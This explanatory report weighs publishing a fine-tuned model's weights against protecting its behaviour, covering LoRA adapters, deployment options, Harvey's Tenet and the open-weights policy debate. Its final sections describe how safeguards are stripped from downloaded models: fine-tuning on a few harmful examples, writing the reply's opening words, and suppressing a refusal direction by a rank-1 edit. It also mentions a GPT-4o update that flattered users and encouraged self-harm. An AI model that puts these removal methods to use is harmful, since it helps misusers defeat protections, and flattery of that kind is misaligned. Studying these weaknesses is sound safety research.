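# Publishing a model's weights or protecting its fine-tuned behaviour: the conflict and a company's options

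## Model weights, fine-tuning and the ways to deploy a model

A large language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Many companies take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further instead of training one from scratch. This further training, called fine-tuning, can teach the model to refuse certain requests, follow house rules, keep to a tone or master a specialist task. To let other people use the result, the company can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, or it can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model.

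Publishing a model's weights lets users run the model on their own machines, keep their data to themselves and adapt the model to their needs. It also lets them alter what the company trained, study it and pass on copies. A company may want to keep its fine-tuned behaviour unchanged, its method secret and access revocable, and publication makes all three harder.

### From weights to an answer

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that "overlay the model architecture" to produce an output from an input. The architecture specifies how many layers the calculation has and which numbers the program multiplies together. The weights supply the learned values for that calculation and are stored as a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters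 according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

To answer a prompt, the program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, it multiplies these lists by large tables of weights (matrices) and mixes information between the tokens. It then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that each token comes next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end. The model contains no list of rules or permitted answers for the program to consult.

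A chat works the same way. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, explains that models only continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained for chat. A base model that receives a question may answer it or may add more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Fine-tuning for chat uses conversations in a fixed layout, with special tokens that mark where the user's message starts and stops and where the reply begins. A chat template puts a new conversation into this layout. Even two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different special tokens, and either would perform far worse with the other's. If the token that opens the reply is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead.

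Whoever runs the model assembles this sequence. Hugging Face also documents how to write the first words of the reply and let the model continue from there, which is useful for getting answers in a set format. The company decides whether customers may do this on a hosted service, but it cannot control whether people do it with a downloaded model.

### Fine-tuning by examples and by reward

Fine-tuning by examples needs pairs of a prompt x and a desired answer y. The training program checks what probability the model gives to each token of the desired answer, and then adjusts the weights slightly so that the probability rises. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all pairs and all tokens, of

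log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

that is, the log-probability of each token of the answer given the prompt and the answer so far. A company teaches a refusal in exactly this way, by pairing a harmful request with a polite no. It teaches a tone or a legal drafting style in this way too.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's answers, but no example answers. The score may come from checking a mathematical result, or from a second model trained on people's preferences. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the average more probable and the others less probable. The examples, prompts and preferences used in either kind of training are the company's alignment data.

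Both kinds of training start from a matrix of weights and end with another matrix of the same size. If W₀ is a matrix in the base model and W the same matrix after fine-tuning, then

W = W₀ + D

where D is the change. Taken over all the matrices, D is everything that the company's own training added.

In ordinary fine-tuning, D has as many entries as W₀. Hu and colleagues, then at Microsoft, found that a D built from far fewer numbers often works as well. Their method, LoRA, freezes W₀ and writes D as the product of two thin matrices, D = BA (omitting a constant scaling factor). If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, D has about 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have only 65,536. These extra weights, stored separately from the base model, are called an adapter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one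 fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. The program can apply the adapter alongside the base model as it runs, or merge the two into W beforehand and later subtract BA to recover W₀.

Experiments in Thinking Machines' 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret* suggest that an adapter can usually hold a serious fine-tuning despite its small size. Adapters generally matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples. They fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could store, and in some runs also when the training program processed a large batch of examples before each adjustment of the weights. In reinforcement learning, they matched full fine-tuning even at the smallest possible size, with B one column wide. The article attributes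 this to how little information such training provides. An answer marked right or wrong carries about one bit, so a run with some 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers to each delivers about 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter for the model in question, Llama-3.1-8B, has 3 million parameters.

So a file that fits on a memory stick can contain nearly all that a company wants to protect. If the company merges it into a public base model, anyone who has the merged weights W can still recover the changes made by fine-tuning by subtracting the base weights W₀.

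### Refusals and skills in the same numbers

If the refusals and the skills were in separate parts of D, a company could seal the refusals and let users adapt the skills. Two groups of researchers have looked for such a division.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted base weights from aligned weights to find the directions in which the weights had moved most, which earlier work had treated as responsible for safety. They then trained the models further, once on mathematics problems and once on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. Compared with random selections of the same size, this part made the models trained on mathematics better at mathematics and those trained on harmful answers more harmful, so the directions were effective for learning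 of any kind. In another test, the researchers trained on mathematics with 20 per cent harmful examples mixed in, then removed the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for locating a "safety region", at scales from single weights to whole layers, using ten sets of harmful prompts. A real region should be the same for every set. They could not reproduce the method that works on layers. For the other three, the weights found in all ten regions were usually 28 to 72 per cent of those found in at least one, and 1 per cent in one extreme case. The overlap shrank further when they excluded weights that also mattered for harmless tasks.

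Neither result proves that a separable safety part is impossible. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear directions, in models of at most about 7 billion weights, and Li and colleagues leave open that better methods might find what theirs did not. But at present a company cannot identify the part of its model that produces refusals and lock it. Any further training can change the refusals along with the model's other behaviour, often at little cost.

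### Open-weight and open-source

Open-weight and open-source models differ, though people often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must therefore supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release needs to contain only the parameters. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines open models by the weights alone, so the data and code may stay private and the licence may restrict use. Kimi K3, for instance, is released under Moonshot AI's own *Kimi K3 License* (2026).

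The Open Source Initiative objects that outsiders cannot reproduce or properly audit a model's training from its weights alone. This limitation helps a company that wants to keep its alignment data secret, because it can publish the weights without the data. Outsiders may still be able to recover some of the data from the weights.

### Who holds the weights

There are many arrangements between full secrecy and full publication. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes openness as a spectrum, on which a developer can open or restrict each component separately. The company's three aims depend mainly on who has a runnable copy of the weights.

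| Form of deployment | Who holds usable weights | What users can change | Can the company end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The company or its cloud provider | Their prompts and some settings | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider of the service | Behaviour, through training that the provider can screen | Yes |
| On-premises | The customer | Anything, unless contract or hardware prevents it | Only through contract or hardware |
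| On-device | Each owner of a device, behind the device's protections | Anything, once past those protections | Partly, through updates |
| Partial release | Users hold one part, the company the rest | The part they hold | For the part it withholds |
| Full publication | Anyone | Anything | No |

In a hosted service, customers send text through a website or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests) and receive text back. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the operator can track users, watch for risky activity and limit the rate of requests. But customers have to send their data to the operator. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a dilemma, because an API puts users' privacy at risk and publishing the weights takes away the developer's control over the model.

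Hosted fine-tuning lets customers upload their own examples while the provider does the training and keeps the weights. The provider can oversee the process and filter the training data, which is no longer possible once a model is downloadable, as *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) points out. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model in this way never holds W, so it has nothing to publish and depends on the provider's plans. For example, OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that its self-service fine-tuning would change. According to the email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their finished models will run until OpenAI retires the base model.

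On-premises deployment puts the model on machines that the customer owns or controls. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want this, since sensitive records then never leave the building. On-device deployment puts the model on phones and laptops. Apple offered developers a toolkit for training adapters for the language model built into its devices. An adapter is of little use without the exact W₀ that it modifies, and each of these adapters fitted only one version of Apple's model. In the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple said that it no longer supports adapters as of OS 27.

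In a partial release, the company publishes some of what a user needs, such as a base model without the adapter, and withholds the rest. Wang and colleagues propose a variant in which the company converts some of the weights into other numbers. The model still runs with these numbers, though several times more slowly. In their tests, the numbers did not let users reconstruct the original weights.

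A fully published model can still be too large to run at home. A download of 1.56 terabytes, for example, is far beyond an ordinary laptop. Users can instead rent machines from a cloud provider or use a platform that hosts published models. Kapoor and colleagues note that in all these cases the original developer does not see the use by default.

### The conflict in four steps

1. Running a model on one's own machine requires usable weights. Every token of every answer comes from multiplying by W, so the processor must have those numbers, or others that do the same work, at that moment. Encrypting the file protects it in storage and in transit, but something on the machine has to decrypt it. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor, try to keep even the machine's operator from reading it there.

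2. Whoever has usable weights can edit them. A user can add a further change to W just as the company added D to W₀, and nothing in a matrix of numbers distinguishes an authorised change from any other.

3. Whoever has usable weights can copy them. Limiting the download to approved people does not help for long. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, of March 2023, as a demonstration of how hard such limits are to enforce.

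4. Nobody can recall the copies. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 turned out to flatter users excessively and to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A website can take a model down, but the copies already on other people's disks keep working.

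Hosted services usually also run filters, which are separate programs that inspect prompts and answers and block some of them. A company can publish its filters with the weights. Casper and colleagues consider this valuable, but they also call the filters trivial to disable, since whoever runs the model decides which programs run beside it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, contrasts such add-ons with safeguards built into the model, which a user cannot easily separate from it. Once the weights are published, a user can leave out every technical safeguard except the built-in ones, and can change those by editing the weights.

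## Deciding whether to publish and what must be protected

Before a company decides whether to publish, it should list what it wants to protect and from whom. "Protecting the model" can mean three different aims:

- Integrity: the model goes on behaving as the company trained it. It refuses what it refused at release and follows the same house rules.
- Secrecy: outsiders cannot find out how the company produced this behaviour. This covers the training method and the alignment data.
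- Revocability: the company can end a user's access, and can replace a faulty version for everyone.

A company can achieve secrecy, integrity or revocability without achieving the others. If it publishes its method and data but runs the model only on its own servers, it gives up secrecy but keeps integrity and revocability. It loses those two if it publishes only the weights, though it may keep some of its secrets.

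The people a company has to consider also want different things. A rival wants a comparable product without paying to develop it. A paying customer wants a model that suits its work, and usually means no harm. Someone misusing the model wants help that the company trained it to refuse. A thief copies weights that the company has not published.

| | Integrity | Secrecy | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|
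| Rivals | Retrain the model into a competing product | Learn the method, or recover the training data | Keep selling a copy after the company withdraws the model |
| Paying customers | Adapt the model and may weaken its safeguards by accident | May come across other customers' material if the company trained on it | Keep using a copy after the contract ends |
| Misusers | Remove the refusals | Have little use for the method | Carry on after the company has banned them |
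| Thieves | Can make any of these changes | May take the data in the same break-in | Hold access that the company never granted |

Publishing the weights makes stealing them pointless, since anyone can download them. But it gives rivals, customers and people who would misuse the model everything a thief would have gained.

### The example of Harvey Tenet

Harvey sells AI software to law firms and to companies' legal departments. For years it sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It paid a rival for each request, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. In August 2026 Harvey introduced its own model, Tenet, which it fine-tuned from Kimi K3 for long, multi-step legal tasks.

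Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 training tasks. Each has a short request like one a law firm partner might write, a folder of case documents, and a checklist of about 50 points that the finished work must meet. Lawyers on Harvey's staff and others hired through outside firms invented disputes and case files for the training. Harvey also used synthetic and publicly available legal data, but no customer data.

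Harvey used reinforcement learning, with a second model grading eight attempts at each task against the checklist. Training took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 processors, or roughly 200,000 processor-hours if they ran continuously. The result is an adapter of the kind described above, in which each matrix B has 64 columns.

Harvey tested Tenet on its own Legal Agent Benchmark, where a model passes a task only if it meets every point on the checklist. Fireworks AI, which trained Tenet with Harvey, reports that Tenet passed 19.7 per cent of tasks and the original Kimi K3 passed 10.8 per cent. Cost per task hardly changed, at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for K3. On a companion test about contracts, Tenet passed 11.3 per cent and K3 9.3 per cent, but that test has only 50 tasks, so the difference amounts to one task.

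A fourth figure, from a test of corporate law by the company Mercor, matters more for the decision to publish. Tenet scored 74.0 per cent on the test and K3 scored 58.8 per cent, a gain of about 15 points. But Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness, the program that gives a model tools and documents, and the original K3 scored 67.5 per cent in the same harness. More than half of the gain therefore came from Harvey's software, which Harvey would still have to itself if it published the weights. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, by contrast, Tenet ran in the standard public harness with one small addition, so most of the improvement there should come from the weights.

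Harvey did not say in its announcement who may hold Tenet's weights. It calls Tenet its "first post-trained open-weight model", but "open-weight" seems to refer to the base model, and The Next Web describes Tenet as proprietary. At least one supplier, Fireworks, handles the weights, because it trains and serves models on the same platform, so Harvey depends on Fireworks' security as well as its own.

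Harvey's main reason to keep the weights private is competition. Its Swedish competitor Legora sells to many of the same firms. If Harvey published Tenet, Legora could download a model that took two months to train and build it into its own product, unless a licence prohibited this. Harvey has less of its method left to protect, because it has released the Legal Agent Benchmark, whose tasks have the same structure as the training tasks, and has described the scoring and the training algorithm in some detail. A rival would still have to pay lawyers to write its own training tasks and checklists.

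Harvey's law-firm customers have their own secrets to protect. Harvey trained Tenet without customer data, so one firm could not extract another firm's files from it. But Harvey also wants firms to build specialised models and "own their intelligence". In one experiment, it worked with the company Engram to train a smaller model on a synthetic version of a law firm's accumulated files, so that the weights stored some of the files' contents. With real files, the weights would contain confidential client information, and the law firm would need protection from everyone else who handled the weights, including Harvey and its suppliers.

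Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) questions whether law firms have much of a secret to protect, because they exchange documents with the other side and rivals learn from them. It accepts that a firm's way of working with a particular client may be special. This is a fair objection to the claim that a firm's methods give it a lasting advantage, but lawyers have to keep a client's affairs confidential whether or not those affairs are unusual.

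Misusers have little to gain from Tenet. Harvey's training added legal skill, and anyone who wants to strip the refusals from a model of this size can start with K3, whose weights are public. A thief would need to copy only the adapter to rebuild Tenet from those weights.

Harvey already sends each task to whichever model suits it best. If Tenet turned out to make serious mistakes, Harvey could withdraw it the same day and send the work to other models, but it could not withdraw a copy that a firm was running itself.

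### The case for publishing

Harvey could build Tenet in this way only because Moonshot had published K3. When Moonshot introduced K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and within days it stopped accepting new subscriptions. It still published the weights as planned. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the journalist Krywko (2026) looked into the reasons. Moonshot did not comment, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, offered an explanation.

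US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, so Moonshot cannot serve everyone who wants to use its K3 model. Once the weights are public, cloud companies can run K3 on hardware they have already paid for. Moonshot's influence grows with every company that adopts the model, and it can still sell subscriptions and API access. Earlier Kimi models spread in this way. Their adopters include the coding company Cursor, which used Kimi to help build its Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash (Fortune, 2026).

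Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has spoken of openness as part of a national strategy. In a China Daily interview carried by BCCCI, he said China's willingness to share models and technical breakthroughs accelerates progress worldwide. Neither his remarks nor Chan's analysis shows how much money Moonshot gains or loses by publishing.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, made a broader case for open weights in Nvidia's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They urged US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They argued that open weights increase competition and let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training one from scratch. Customers, they said, can control their own data, run models wherever they need to and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They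 also argued that closed models are not safe by default, since attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Thinking Machines, a US start-up that published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026, puts more emphasis on who gets to shape a model. Every model carries its makers' assumptions and biases, and the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that outsiders can inspect and revise them if they have the weights. The article also gives examples of research that depended on such access, including work that showed how shallow refusals are and how easily they can be removed.

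Some of these benefits do not require publishing the weights to everyone. A company can give a hospital a copy of the model to run on its own premises without giving one to anyone else. Safety researchers can also study the weights under controlled conditions, which Thinking Machines itself proposes as a step before full release.

A customer with a licensed copy still depends on the supplier, because it may lose the copy when the contract ends. If the aim is that no supplier can ever take the model away, the company has to give up the power to revoke access. Moonshot can likewise use other firms' computing power only if those firms have the weights.

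### Amodei's position and the replies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, answered the letter within days. In a post on Anthropic's website, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry was that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful AI, whether or not they published it. His second was that people might misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could make this risk greater, because safeguards are hard to apply, nobody can monitor use, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights.

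Amodei did not think banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He instead supported tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the signatories on access, competition and customer control, but disputed their claims that openness helps people develop safeguards and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thought it at least as likely that wide access would favour attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Amodei thought tests before release should settle such questions, rather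 than assumptions on either side.

Critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, after Google and OpenAI had joined the original signatories. Before the letter, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could become "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). He meant rules that protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found the cybersecurity concerns credible but argued that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep capable attackers from getting powerful tools. It added that professionals need open models for sensitive data and regulated work.

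Both camps have a financial interest in their position. Anthropic earns money from access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to those who run open ones. We can't tell from these interests whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights, and neither the letter nor Amodei's post contains measurements of this.

A company with a specialist model can often ignore this dispute. The dispute matters for a model that could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

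### When publishing costs little

The three aims conflict with publication only as far as a company needs them. Some companies can do without most of them.

Thinking Machines hopes users will change its model's behaviour. It released Inkling together with paid fine-tuning on its own platform, Tinker. The investor Tunguz explains in *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common* that the weights are free and customers pay to customise them. Integrity in the strict sense would get in the way of this business, because a user who changes Inkling's behaviour may well be paying Thinking Machines for the service.

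Moonshot AI earns money from running K3, so it has more to lose. Other companies could offer the same model more cheaply, without having paid for its development. Moonshot has therefore tried to keep control over who sells K3, though it has given up control over what people do with it. Its licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold.

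It is still unclear whether this protects its income. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* reports that K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, nearly four times its predecessor's price, and that subscriptions sold out within 48 hours. But those sales came before anyone else could host the model.

A company can also publish one model and hold back another. Thomson Reuters lists its smaller legal model as open-weight and also reports results for a larger one. Someone who downloads the smaller model does not get the company's large store of legal information or the research service built on it.

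A company can find out which case applies by putting the unmodified base model into its own product and comparing it with the fine-tuned one. If customers would hardly notice the difference, the advantage lies in the product, and publishing the weights gives rivals little. If the fine-tuned model is much better, the advantage lies in the weights. Harvey's figures are mixed, since its harness explains most of the gain on one test and its training most of the gain on another.

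The company should then check whose secrets are in the training data. If they belong to customers or patients, it should not publish, whatever income it expects, unless it has good evidence that nobody can recover them from the weights. It should also consider what would happen if someone altered the model and passed it on under the company's name. This may be a nuisance for a general writing assistant, but for a model that advises on drug doses it could be a reason to keep the weights private even if no rival wants them.

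Starting with a hosted service makes sense when the answers are unclear, because the company can still publish the weights later. Thinking Machines recommends widening access in stages, from an API to hosted fine-tuning and perhaps to open weights, and taking each step only when the evidence supports it.

A company may also lose less by publishing later, because a fine-tuned model soon becomes outdated. In Legal Agent Benchmark results cited by Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 passed none of the tasks and K3 passed 26.7 per cent. These tests used a different set-up from Harvey's, so the figures are not comparable with Tenet's, but they suggest that a new base model can bring a larger improvement than months of fine-tuning on the old one. Once a company has moved to a newer base, its previous model may be worth little to rivals. The training data keeps its value for longer, because Harvey could use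 the same 1,750 tasks to train a successor to Tenet, and a rival that obtained them could use them to train its own model.

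## How anyone holding the weights can change the model's behaviour

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can carry on training it from the point where the company stopped. The company turned the base weights W₀ into W₀ + D, and the new holder can add a further change, E:

W′ = W₀ + D + E

If the base model is public, the holder can set E to −D and get the base model back, but few people would want to, because they could just download it. Doing this to a copy of Harvey's Tenet, for example, would produce Kimi K3. A new holder usually wants to remove a behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, and keep the skills, which takes a more selective E. Researchers have repeatedly found such an E for refusals, at very little cost.

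### How small a change can be

Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. The base model learns chemistry, law and programming from text, and fine-tuning then changes which answers it is likely to give. A model that has learned to refuse questions about explosives still contains the chemistry. Further training can therefore make the old answers likely again without teaching the model anything new.

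The second round can also use an adapter. Researchers call the number of columns in an adapter's matrix B its rank. For a matrix of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the sizes are:

- full change: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- adapter of rank 16: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 per cent
- adapter of rank 1: 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, or about 0.05 per cent

Merging an adapter into the matrix can change all 16.8 million entries, but the adapter's few numbers limit the possible patterns of change. An adapter can still store a company's fine-tuning or undo part of it.

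### The ten-example result of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models on ten harmful requests paired with answers that complied. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service. Before and after training, they gave both models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 (most harmful). They repeated the experiment with other training data. The table shows the share of answers graded 5 before and after training.

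| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% before, 88.8% after | 0.3% before, 50.0% after |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% before, 91.8% after | 0.3% before, 80.0% after |
| Ten examples of a new, obedient persona | 0% before, 87.3% after | 0% before, 68.2% after |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% before, 31.8% after | 0.3% before, 16.1% after |
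| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% before, 23.9% after | 0.6% before, 12.1% after |

The starting figures vary because the researchers used a different system prompt (the instructions an operator puts before a conversation) with each kind of data. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents. Llama 2 needed only five updates to its weights. The training data didn't include the test requests, so both models had become generally willing to comply.

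These two models are now old, but later ones have the same problem. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI could modify all 21 open-weight models it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Alpaca and Dolly are datasets of everyday tasks with helpful answers, commonly used to train models to follow instructions better. One pass of fine-tuning on either dataset made both models much more harmful, though neither dataset was designed to weaken refusals.

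Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training as its weights change, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. More aggressive training settings generally weakened safety further. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 per cent to about 20 per cent, still well above the original 5.5 per cent.

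A company that publishes a model's weights should therefore expect even well-meaning users to weaken the model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues imagine someone fine-tuning a model as an educational chatbot for high-school students and assuming that the original safety training still works. The chatbot might teach well, so the person who fine-tuned it would have no reason to suspect that it now answers questions it used to refuse.

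### Why so little training is enough

Whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on the first words of its answer, because it generates each new token based on the text so far. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

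A model can appear safe if it has learned little more than how to begin a refusal. Researchers showed this with base models that had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, and the Gemma base model to 85.4 per cent. When the researchers began each answer with the words "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent.

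The safety-trained versions seem to have learned mostly to open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues compared, token by token, the probabilities that the trained and base models gave to a set of harmful answers. The two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The way developers train models can explain this. People who write example answers to harmful requests do not start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers, which nearly always open with a refusal. So neither kind of training gives the model much practice at stopping once it has begun to comply.

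Further training can very quickly overturn a habit that depends on a reply's first few tokens. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two weight updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The probabilities of the opening tokens shifted most. Someone who runs the model may not need to train it, since they can write the opening of the reply themselves. When given the beginning of a harmful answer, the models tested continued it harmfully more than half the time.

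Developers can train a model so that its tendency to refuse extends past the first words of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training. Across three models, its method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method, and the effect was still strong between the 20th and the 100th token. Such training makes supplying the opening words of an answer less effective, but anyone holding the weights can still retrain the model.

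### A narrow set of internal directions

Refusals also depend on a narrow part of the model's calculation. A model represents each token it processes as a list of thousands of numbers. A "direction" is a fixed pattern that can be present in such a list strongly, weakly or not at all.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction in the model's activations that largely controlled refusal. The models answered most harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

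The researchers could make the suppression permanent with a rank-1 change to weight matrices. For a model with 70 billion weights, this cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers. The change did little damage to the models' skills. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

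This finding is compatible with the failed searches for a separate "safety region" in the weights. Those searches looked for the weights that produce refusals, while Arditi and colleagues found a signal that passes through the layers as the model runs. Many weights may contribute to the signal, which would make them hard to find and lock, but someone who wants to stop the refusals only has to block the signal.

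*Minionese* (2026) summarises later work which found that families of directions, not just a single direction, can control refusal. It also describes evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse, so a model whose refusal has been removed may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

### Why adding costs more than removing

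In 2023, Qi and colleagues contrasted the hundred or fewer examples they used to remove a model's refusals with the thousands or millions that developers use for safety training. A developer has to cover a wide range of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. Removing the refusals is easier, because the base model would often have complied anyway.

Adding a skill is expensive for a different reason. Harvey needed specially written tasks and a long training run because K3 could not already do the legal work well enough. A new holder who wants a skill that the model lacks may face similar costs. Publishing the weights thus makes it cheap to remove a model's restraints without giving it new skills, so how much harm the removal can do depends on what the model could already do.

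### Modified copies in circulation

Most users never have to modify a model themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has modified. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Most of the repackaged copies were compressed to run on ordinary computers.

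Other counts differ because researchers search in different ways. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 modified models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. An NPR report, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), looked only at models modified by suppressing refusal directions, of which Hugging Face listed over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs searched by keyword, had GPT-5 sort the results, and counted pages on the site rather than distinct sets of weights. The exact totals therefore mean little, but there are clearly thousands of such models, and their number has grown fast.

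Automation explains much of the recent growth in modified models. 10a Labs counted about 89 original modified models published per month until November 2025. After the release of a tool that modifies models automatically, the rate rose to about 338.

People modify newer models as well as older ones. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release in 2025. 10a Labs also found a company selling access to a modified version of GLM 4.7 Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

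These copies are very hard to withdraw because other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average and host the results under their own accounts, sometimes on other sites. One account responsible for 11 per cent of the repackaged copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but this did not remove the copies held elsewhere.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests. They complied far more often than the unmodified models, which complied 19.2 per cent of the time on average. It is less clear what people use the modified models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 published programs that use or recommend such models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. People NPR interviewed cited security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks as legitimate uses. The developer of one tool for removing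 refusals objected that a few large companies decide what is acceptable.

### The GLM-5.3 report

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because that model could build complete cyberattacks on its own.

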